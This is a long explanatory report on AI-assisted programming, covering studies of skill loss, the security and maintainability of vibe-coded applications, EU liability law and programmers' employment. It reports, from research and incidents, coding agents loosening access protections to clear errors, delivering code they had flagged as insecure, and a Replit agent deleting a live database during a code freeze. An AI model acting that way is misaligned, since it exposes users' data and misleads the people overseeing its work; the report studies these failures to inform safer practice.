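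Anthropic supported the research and sells coding tools, so the result runs against its commercial interest. The experiment lasted only about an hour, though, and the quiz came right after it. Participants received $150 however well they did, and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect than the chat assistant, because they require even less of the person.

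Watching screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| What people did | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
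| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who asked the assistant about concepts or explanations averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked without AI. The other 12 people with the assistant averaged 33%. The experiment can't show that AI does no harm to people who use it to understand the code, because it randomly assigned who got the assistant but not how they used it.

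### Why patterns of use are weaker evidence

Suppose, in an invented example, that half of the developers are strong and would score 80% without AI, and the weaker half would score 54%, for an average of 67%. Suppose also that AI lowers everyone's score by 17 points, however they use it, so the strong developers score 63% and the weaker ones 37%. If strong developers tend to ask about concepts while weaker ones tend to hand over the work, the average scores for these two ways of using AI could differ by up to 26 points, even though the way people used it made no difference.

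If people had been randomly assigned to ask about concepts or hand over the work, about half of each group would have been strong developers. Both groups would have averaged about 50%, and the false pattern would have disappeared. Random assignment also balances things nobody measured, such as curiosity or tiredness. When people choose for themselves, researchers can adjust only for what they recorded.

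The strongest evidence comes from trials in which researchers decide how learners use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one with about a thousand secondary-school students practising mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld solutions scored 127% higher in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam. Because students were assigned to the versions at random, the difference in exam results can be attributed to the tutor's design.

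Even so, Fan points out that such trials assign an interface, not a way of thinking. One student can click through hints without reading them, while another studies a complete solution closely. The results fit well with the idea that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, but none of the trials Fan reviewed assigned people to do that thinking.

Another way to shift people's behaviour is to deduct points for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve logic puzzles worth one point each. Some had no AI, and others had an assistant that deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request, with the amount set at random. People with the smaller deduction made about twice as many requests as those with the larger one, and later, working alone, they improved less than people who never had AI. The evidence for that difference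 is weak, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten, and logic puzzles aren't programming. But setting the deduction at random avoids the problem of stronger and weaker participants choosing different patterns of use.

### A trial in which access to AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's average result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly assigned which students could use AI, and about 70% of the students with access used it, mostly to have concepts explained.

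Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%, on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. On a second test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Some students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and when Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted it, the gain on that test shrank by almost half. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so the smaller, later gain is more trustworthy.

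People had different goals in the two trials. The developers were told to finish as fast as possible, so AI could replace the work they would have learned from. The students had a fixed amount of time and knew they would take a test for prizes. They spent about as long on the task with AI as without it, but with AI they spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Reading also helps on a test of facts about gene editing, whereas finding errors in code probably takes practice at fixing them.

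Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments on AI and learning and also found a modest gain on tests, of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. The average covers many subjects, so it can't show that a programmer who uses AI will learn to program better. It does rule out the claim that having AI available always harms learning.

They also found six experiments, including the one with mathematics students, in which researchers steered learners towards a particular way of using the same AI tool. Steering people to do more of the work themselves raised their later scores in four of the six and made no detectable difference in the other two.

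Their own students showed the familiar pattern, in which those who had AI write for them handed in much better essays on the day but lost that advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. But only 9% of the AI users, about six people, worked purely in this way, and they had chosen to do so.

### Seven years of programming contests

Learning to program takes years, so experiments that last an hour or a week can't follow it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, used records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for the pattern that pasting problems into a chatbot would produce: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. Among most users, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained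 about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain.

Among people who had also reached the finals of two international contests that forbid AI and have supervisors in the room, however, the link with slower progress was small enough to be due to chance. Among the finalists who took up the sport after AI tools arrived, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores at one of the contests. Yao interprets this to mean that some people use AI to practise more while others use it instead of practising, and that the qualifying rounds, which also forbid AI, mostly let through the first group.

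This is one possible explanation of an association. People who think longer before submitting also solve more problems on the first attempt, and people who reach an international final probably differ from other users in talent and motivation. Codeforces ratings are also an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because nobody supervises the contests. The study is useful mainly because it covers years of ordinary practice, unlike the experiments.

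Evidence from other occupations is mixed. Yao cites a three-month experiment in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafting, but in a later task without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. Call-centre staff who had used an AI assistant worked faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced. But after clinics introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies, doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. These doctors already had the skill, so experienced programmers may also be at risk of losing theirs.

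### If agents also do the repairs

Programmers rarely read the machine code their programs compile to, and most manage fine without doing so. Perhaps the same will become true of generated source code. A student in *(Im)Paired Programming* asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you".

Generated code is only partly comparable to machine code. A compiler follows the source code exactly, so a programmer can find out what her program does by reading the source. A prompt leaves many decisions to the model, and only the generated code records all of them. The comparison becomes more accurate as people write fuller specifications and tests, because those also record what the program must do, and a person can read them without reading the code.

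Oertel and colleagues define a person's "cognitive debt" as a lack of the understanding needed for a specific task. By that definition, someone who never has to work on the code has no cognitive debt. In the earlier example, the programmer lost her 20-minute saving only because she made the repairs herself. If an agent makes them reliably, she loses very little by not understanding the code.

The reply therefore holds for programs that an agent can repair or that people can do without. If the van page breaks while the agent is unavailable, the office can go back to its paper diary. The reply holds less well for a payroll system, where staff need their wages on Friday and a wrong repair may go unnoticed. Yao similarly argues that losing skill looks harmless only while AI is always available and reliable, and that catching AI's errors on the hardest tasks takes expertise. Current agents still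 fail many of those tasks. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and concluded that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

Many of those developers also said they had learned new skills with AI, and more than a third said they had done work that was previously beyond them. These are self-reports, and the survey didn't test what the developers could do without AI. But being able to take on unfamiliar work is a benefit that a quiz on one library would not measure.

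The reply is stronger for understanding a particular program than for skill in general. A skilled programmer can read an unfamiliar program when something goes wrong, perhaps with a model explaining it, but someone who never learned to program can't catch up in an afternoon. Skill in judging code has so far come largely from writing it, often in the junior jobs whose future is now uncertain. That skill also helps people say what they want even when they never read the code, as the Zurich experiment with hidden code suggested.

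A finished program no longer shows who has that skill, so the skill has to be tested separately. An MIT committee that Yao cites suggests letting students use AI freely on course assignments but having them take the main assessment without it.

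## What goes wrong when nobody checks the generated code?

The van manager checks her page by using it. Suppose she asks for another rule, that only staff may see the bookings, and the app builder adds a sign-in box. The calendar appears when she signs in and disappears when she signs out, so as far as she can tell, the rule works.

The booking app's sign-in box only controls what the page displays. The bookings are stored in a database, and if the model didn't write rules restricting access to it, anyone can retrieve everyone's bookings, signed in or not.

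### Why trying the program misses these faults

| Part of the program | What the manager sees | What may be true |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | A sign-in box keeps strangers out | The database answers strangers too |
| Error handling | "Booking saved" appears after each booking | The message also appears when saving fails |
| Stored secrets | Nothing, since a password has no visible effect | The database password is in a file that every visitor's browser downloads |

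The manager tries the program only as it is meant to be used, which doesn't show whether its access rules block people who use it in other ways.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found a sign-in page where the coding agent had left a note to add the password check later. The check was never added, so the live application let people in without verifying their passwords. An owner who always typed the right password would not have noticed the problem.

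Researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely, and audited 200 that were live on the web. Automated audits flagged possible flaws, and two researchers checked each one. They confirmed 1,186 flaws in 182 of the applications (91%) and rated two thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. The most widespread flaw, a missing or incomplete check on who may see or change something, affected 64% of the applications.

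Of the flaws, 55% broke a security rule that the user had never stated and that has no visible effect. Another 8% came from the correction loop. When a protection blocked something the user wanted, the agent loosened it to clear the error message, which looks to the user like a successful repair.

The 91% shows that whether an application works is a poor guide to whether it is secure. Deng and colleagues did not audit hand-written applications in the same way, so the figure is not evidence that language models write worse applications than people do.

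### How often does generated code fail security tests?

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, tests models on 80 coding tasks that can be completed securely or insecurely, using prompts that don't mention security. In the 2025 round, models wrote insecure code 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July, reports 44%. GPT-5.5 did best of the 11 new models but still failed 32% of the time.

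These averages depend on the mix of tasks, because pass rates differ widely between kinds of flaw. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 87% of the tests on choosing an encryption method, but only 15% and 12% of the tests on two flaws that depend on how text from users travels through a program. Veracode also tests models without the agent software that lets them run and correct their work.

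In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real security flaws, removed the code around each one and had six agents rewrite it at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project. The instructions described only what the code should do, and hidden tests checked whether it worked and whether it avoided the original flaw. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but it both worked and was secure in 16% to 25%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest on this combined measure.

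Each task comes from a place where somebody had already written insecure code, so 25% is not the chance that an ordinary program is secure. The differences between kinds of flaw are more informative. Agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts where security depended on handling the computer's memory carefully, which good programmers do anyway, but in under 1% of attempts where the program had to withhold information. The code doesn't show which information is private, just as the van page's code doesn't show that journeys are private.

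Agents have improved much more at making code work than at making it secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier benchmark in which the best agent produced working code in 57% of tasks and secure code in 11.8%, so about a fifth of its working solutions were secure. In the 2026 benchmark, 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were secure. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks.

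### Feeling sure of insecure code

The best-known experiment on confidence, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming problems. It randomly assigned 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model that is now very old.

| Problem | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
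|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a message | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Keeping a program inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the fifth problem were mixed. The group without the assistant had only 14 people, so each person counts for seven percentage points. Across all five problems, after adjusting for people's background, chance alone would produce a difference between the groups as large as the one observed about 6% of the time.

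On every problem, people with the assistant still rated their answers as more secure than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure answers.

Later experiments with newer models have not found that assistants make professionals' code less secure, or clearly more secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built a small web application with sign-in, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The three groups' security scores did not differ significantly, though the experiment could have missed a small effect. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

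In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professionals did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but did not significantly improve its security. The researchers had told everyone that security would count, yet only two people mentioned it in their prompts. Many believed that their insecure code was secure.

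Automation bias means accepting an automated system's recommendations without adequate checking. In *‘Vibe coding’ is fun and easy, but there’s a major catch*, Azad and Chugh (2026) apply the term to people building their first app. The bias becomes over-reliance when the error rate and the stakes call for more checking than the person does. A page that stores staff movements, for example, needs more checking than a recipe box, which needs little.

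Better models may make over-reliance more likely. When code failed to run nearly half the time, people regularly saw the model make mistakes. Now about nine programs in ten work in tests like Wu and Ge's, and the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that users can't see.

### Code that becomes hard to change

Unread code can also become difficult to maintain. Fowler argues that vibe coding quickly produces a lot of badly structured code, which is then hard to modify, even for a language model.

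The evidence on maintenance is weaker than the evidence on security. Much of it comes from companies that sell tools for reviewing or measuring code, and Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk*, bring it together:

- CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests and found 10.8 problems in each one written partly by AI, against 6.5 in the others. It had to infer which were which from labels.
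- GitClear examined 153 million changed lines from 2021 to 2024. Duplicated code rose about fourfold, while refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, fell from 25% of changes to under 10%.
- Faros AI followed 22,000 developers. They completed 34% more tasks, but incidents per pull request rose by 243%.

None of these companies assigned AI at random, so other changes in how people work could explain part of the results. Still, duplicated code could plausibly cause problems that build up over time. If the rule about who may cancel a booking appears in six places, and an agent finds each place 95% of the time, it will miss at least one in about a quarter of its attempts to change the rule.

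Deng and colleagues traced 110 of the 1,186 flaws in their study to changes that agents made in some places but not others. In one application, the agent added an access check to a new part of the program but left 11 older parts without it.

### Three failures and the missing checks

The public register of software vulnerabilities includes CVE-2025-48757, a flaw in sites built with Lovable. The sites' databases lacked adequate rules on which records each visitor could read, so strangers could reach users' data without signing in. The entry gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The missing check was a test of what the database would return to someone without an account.

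Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lacked the same check. Its creator had said, "I didn't write a single line of code for this app". In February 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database had no such rules. According to Michels and colleagues, this exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords, and about 4.75 million database records.

In the third failure, in July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Reading the generated code would not have prevented this. The missing check was a limit on the agent's access, because an account without permission to delete anything would protect the database even if the model ignored an instruction to leave it alone.

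### Safer defaults and better requests

Deng and colleagues tested ways of preventing flaws by replaying 70 of the cases they had found. They restored each program to its state before the flaw appeared, requested the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw returned. They ran each set-up three times per case, for a total of 210 runs per set-up.

| Set-up | How often the flaw returned |
|---|---|
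| Short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Same request to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Request also asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Tool also has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request also says the code must be "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. Non-programmers therefore gain nothing by imitating technical language. They do better to say what the program is for and that real people will depend on it.

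Wu, Ge and colleagues also found that adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%, though it barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even with this reminder, agents almost never withheld private information correctly, so the manager has to specify who may see what.

Asking for security can reduce the problems scanners report, though it can also add risks. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two agents each build 100 small web applications with and without a paragraph of security requirements, 400 programs in all. With the paragraph, scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application, and serious problems in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54.

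But the agents also roughly doubled the number of outside packages they used, and serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages were unnecessary. Among applications that had no users or accounts, the agents added sign-in packages to 36 of 38 when the prompt included the paragraph, and to 17 of 38 when it didn't. Andročec suggests matching the requirements to the application and naming the packages to use.

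A platform can protect people who don't know what to ask for. If its databases refuse every request that no rule allows, a forgotten rule leaves the calendar empty, and the manager will notice. But when she reports the problem, the agent may fix it by opening the database to everyone. Deng and colleagues found agents loosening protections in this way. The platform would have to block that change, or at least explain it in words she understands.

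### Scanners and second models

Automatic scanners search code and running programs for known patterns, such as a password in a public file or a package with a published flaw. They are easy to run on every change. But these patterns don't include an app's own rules, such as that drivers shouldn't see each other's journeys, so a clean report is weak evidence that the access rules are right. Scanners also raise false alarms. Andročec set aside 11% of the reported problems as probably false, and did not confirm that anyone could exploit the rest.

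Language models can judge whether an access rule makes sense, and they often recognise flaws that they have just written. In the experiments for *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents copied flaws from existing code and then identified them in 69.9% of later reviews. Deng and colleagues report that in 21% of the replays where the flaw returned, the agent had noted the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. A review therefore has to be able to stop a release, because a warning in a comment or final message does not keep insecure code out of it.

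Using a different model as reviewer should help, since models miss different things. In Wu and Ge's benchmark of 450 tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 113 (25%) securely and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 111, but 162 (36%) were solved securely by at least one of the two. That 36% is an optimistic estimate of what review by a second model could achieve, because a model that avoids a flaw in its own code may still miss it in another model's. For 252 of the tasks, none of the six models tested produced a secure solution.

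A non-programmer would also struggle to use the review. Deng and colleagues' automated audits produced 2,125 possible flaws after duplicates were merged, and 44% failed the later checks. The manager can't tell which warnings are real, and telling the agent to fix them all risks new mistakes. In *SecProbe* (2026), a test of 353 security repairs, the best combination of model and tool completed only 28%.

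### Limited permissions and staged release

Limits on an agent's access work even when nobody is paying attention, unlike asking a person to approve each action. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully still often approve actions without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. For the van page, the agent could work on a copy of the database with invented bookings, and the office could keep a backup that the agent can't delete.

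This would probably have prevented the Replit loss, which an agent caused while building the program, but not the leaks at Moltbook or in the Lovable applications, which the finished programs allowed.

Releasing a program to a few people first limits the harm from faults that users notice. If a fault spoils one booking in 200, a trial with 40 bookings has an 18% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 600 has a 95% chance. An open database spoils no bookings, so the office could run the trial for a year without learning about it, though the trial would still put fewer people's data at risk than a full release would.

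### When is expert review worth paying for?

An expert can ask what the program is supposed to protect and then test whether it does, which the other remedies can't do. In the earlier cost example, a failure had a 2% chance and would cost $100,000. A review that cut the chance to 0.5% would be worth up to $1,500. If the possible loss were $5,000, the same review would be worth at most $75, and the office would do better to accept the risk.

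Fowler advises keeping vibe coding for disposable software. This advice assumes that the few people who use the software understand the risks. Deng and colleagues advise treating generated applications as prototypes, because none of the set-ups they tested removed every flaw. Size is a poor guide to risk. The smallest applications they tested had more flaws per thousand lines than the largest, and the van page stores a record of where everybody goes with only a few hundred lines of code.

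The reviewer needs to read the code, but the manager can prepare questions for the review. Who should be able to read and change each kind of record? Where does the program keep its passwords? What happens if saving fails, and has anyone tried restoring the backup?

### Who answers for the harm?

Deng and colleagues write that the agent makes most of the design decisions, but tools often leave security review and upkeep to users who can't do them. Azad and Chugh insist that people must remain responsible for what the code does, but that principle doesn't specify which people.

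Some organisations have responded with rules for their programmers. In March 2026, Amazon's online shop had two large failures, and an internal document mentioned a run of incidents involving "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon publicly disputed that AI was the cause and blamed misconfigured access controls. According to Michels and colleagues, it then began a 90-day programme requiring two people to review every change to about 335 critical systems. The Linux project requires contributors to label AI-assisted code and does not let AI agents give the formal sign-off required of human contributors.

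Such rules don't reach the van manager, whose page no engineer ever sees. The security company RedAccess reported in May 2026 that it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Replit and similar tools, roughly 5,000 of which held sensitive company data. A company can't review tools it doesn't know about, so a rule for staff-built software would have to start with a register of those tools, a named owner for each, and a list of data they may not hold without a review.

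For software supplied in the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design products securely and fix flaws during a support period, normally at least five years. Their duty to report actively exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under their own name, so a person who sells a vibe-coded phone app takes on these duties even if they can't read the code.

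The Act covers only software supplied commercially, which can include free apps that earn money in other ways. It doesn't cover tools that an office builds for itself or non-commercial open-source software. It also generally excludes services that run only as websites and aren't part of a wider product. Since 96% of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected were web applications, the Act may not apply to much of what non-programmers build.

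The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts may presume a defect or its link to the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

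The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. It exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. No court has yet decided under the directive whether the company behind a language model shares liability for code the model wrote.

If the van page exposed everyone's journeys, staff would therefore have to rely mainly on the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. It makes the organisation that decides how to use personal data responsible for keeping it secure. The manager's employer would have to answer for the leak, even though nobody in the office could read the code.

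## What is happening to programmers' jobs?

If one programmer can now do work that used to take two, an employer may need fewer programmers. But the work also becomes cheaper, so customers may order more software. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes both effects for jobs in general and calls the net result uncertain.

### How demand decides the outcome

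Suppose customers buy 100 programs a year and each takes programmers 1,000 hours. Language models then halve the labour, to 500 hours per program. If customers still buy 100 programs, programmers lose half their hours. They keep all their hours only if customers buy 200.

How much sales rise depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the number of units sold.

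```
programs sold = 100 × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity
hours of work = programs sold × 500
```

The price halves only if it consists entirely of programmers' pay. If it also covers servers, sales staff and profit, and programmers' pay makes up 80% of it, the price falls by 40%.

| Elasticity | Hours if the price falls by 50% | Hours if the price falls by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71,000 | 65,000 |
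| 1 | 100,000 | 83,000 |
| 1.5 | 141,000 | 108,000 |

With the smaller price cut, the elasticity has to be about 1.36 for programmers to keep their hours.

Extra programs also create work for programmers only if programmers write them. If customers want 200 programs but office staff like the van manager make 60 of them in an app builder, programmers get the other 140, or 70,000 hours of work. However, in line with the weak-link estimate, labour per finished program has probably fallen much less than labour per line of code, because people still have to review and release the software.

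So far, demand for software in the United States has grown fast enough to keep adding jobs for developers. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, calculates that output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. He puts the growth of total software output at about 9.3% a year. With output per developer growing 6.0% a year, that requires about 3% more developers each year.

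These figures can't show why demand rose, because companies might have bought more software in those years even at the old prices. Bessen also warns that the pattern can end. Throughout the 19th century, machines cut the labour needed to make each yard of cloth, but textile employment grew because people bought so much more cloth. By the mid-20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer brought in many extra sales, and further automation cut jobs.

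### More programmers, but slower growth

Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Lemire (2026) reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers also made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000. These figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show how many programmers would have had jobs without language models.

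In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, which covers about 5.7 million American jobs. They estimated that coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterwards.

Part of that slowdown could come from the industries that employ coders, since a shrinking industry tends to need fewer workers of all kinds. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them on its staff. Actual coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than this estimate, a difference of roughly 500,000 jobs over three years.

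Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of the people concerned will have found other work, perhaps work that uses their programming skills. The estimate is also uncertain. The gap opened mainly from mid-2024, which is consistent with an effect of AI, but a statistical test put the turning point at June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. When Crane and Soto counted a slightly larger or smaller set of occupations as coders, most estimates still pointed the same way, but about half of them could be due to chance. Firms may also have hired less because they expected AI to save labour, before it had saved any.

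Crane and Soto include other occupations besides developers. Growth of 1% a year would have added fewer than 200,000 jobs across the whole group, while by Bessen's count developers alone gained 400,000. If both figures are right, the other coding occupations shrank. Some of that decline may only be a change of job title, since the number of people called "computer programmers" has been falling for decades.

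### Beginners have lost the most

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million Americans a month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

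Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Those already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and there was no similar pattern where they use it to help them do the task. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK.

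The 19% covers every exposed occupation, including bookkeeping and customer service, so it is not an estimate for programmers. There are fewer figures on young developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT, though the difference later narrowed. The hiring slowdown could explain the faster rise, because average pay among young developers goes up if firms mainly stop hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

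Job advertisements also point to fewer openings. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* that postings for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped, according to figures from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code. If those four years began in 2022, the comparison starts near the top of a hiring boom. Crane and Soto cite data from the job site Indeed in which openings for software developers of all levels fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were useful, then stayed mostly flat.

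In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office jobs. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not clearly differ between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

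The case for blaming AI is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and young people's hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Whatever the cause, newcomers suffer most when experienced workers stay in their jobs and firms hire little.

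### Interest rates, over-hiring and a tax rule

Several other things changed for American programmers in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and people then went back to spending less on online services. A tax change also required companies to deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of in the year they paid them.

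Interest rates explain little of the gap among young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to rates, the gap barely changed, and it kept widening after rates had peaked. Their measure of sensitivity is based mostly on data from before 2020 and reflects goods-producing industries more than offices, so it may miss some of the effect.

Over-hiring is a better explanation for total employment at technology firms. Crane and Soto found that employment in the industries with the most coders is about where its growth before the pandemic would predict. Over-hiring would explain why the industry got smaller, but not why coders make up a shrinking share of its staff.

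The tax rule could affect programmers more than their colleagues, so comparing them with the rest of their industry doesn't remove the rule's effect. Studies disagree about whether the rule reduced research spending. Programmer employment also fell behind in industries with few programmers, where the rule should matter less.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same gap when they repeated their analysis without technology firms, and then without computer occupations. Over-hiring in technology and the tax rule therefore can't explain the general pattern. These checks don't measure how much either factor affected young programmers, who are among the people left out.

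Education is harder to adjust for. The most exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and adjusting for that halves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from about 18 points to 9. If graduate jobs were declining for reasons unrelated to AI, 9 is the better estimate. But language models may be best at the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at about 2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Some young programmers have probably lost or missed out on a job because of AI, but these studies don't show how many.

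### Working in unfamiliar languages

Programmers who have jobs are also taking on different work. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first commit that listed Claude as a co-author, and compared early adopters with later adopters who hadn't yet started using it.

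In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages than expected, against an average of 0.9 before. They also started 1.2 more languages that were new to them in the records, about four times the usual rate. Developers who had worked in only a few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range. About two-thirds of the increase in languages remained when Quispe and Xu excluded every commit that credited Claude, though some of the remaining commits may still have involved AI.

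Adopting Claude Code and starting to use a new language may have a common cause. A Python programmer who decides to write a phone app in Swift may install Claude Code because she doesn't know Swift, so the two happen together even if she would have managed without it. Quispe and Xu, who both have ties to GitHub, therefore call their result an association. They also stress that it concerns what people can deliver, not what they can write unaided. The experiments on skill formation give little reason to expect that people learn the language along the way.

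Knowing a particular programming language is now worth less to employers. A company that once needed a Python programmer and a Swift programmer might now manage with one programmer. It might also create a phone app that it would never have hired a second programmer to build.

### One engineer on a four-person project

Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, gave a single engineer a project it had planned for a team of four. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineer used one AI agent to draw up requirements, another to turn them into detailed specifications, and two more to write code. The engineer closely reviewed the code containing business rules and left routine parts, such as connections between systems, to an agent working alone.

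The project was a system for signing documents digitally that had to work with the bank's existing software. The plan was for four people to spend eighteen weeks on it, or 72 person-weeks. One engineer finished it in nine weeks, using an eighth of the planned labour. If every project went this way, the bank would need eight times as many projects to keep its programmers equally busy.

One project can't show that most would. The comparison is with a plan, because no team of four built the same system. The engineer had over eight years' experience, four of them with this bank's technology. The engineer also helped collect the data, and three of the five authors work for the bank. Every integration test passed, but the agents had written the tests, and features could not go live until their tests passed. Other people still did some of the work. A specialist checked that people with disabilities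 could use the system, and a reviewer approved each release.

Those approvals also limited the speed. Work completed per hour rose more than fivefold between the first three weeks and the last three, partly because the type of work changed, but each piece still took 15 to 20 days to get through. The models date from 2025, so a similar engineer could probably work faster today.

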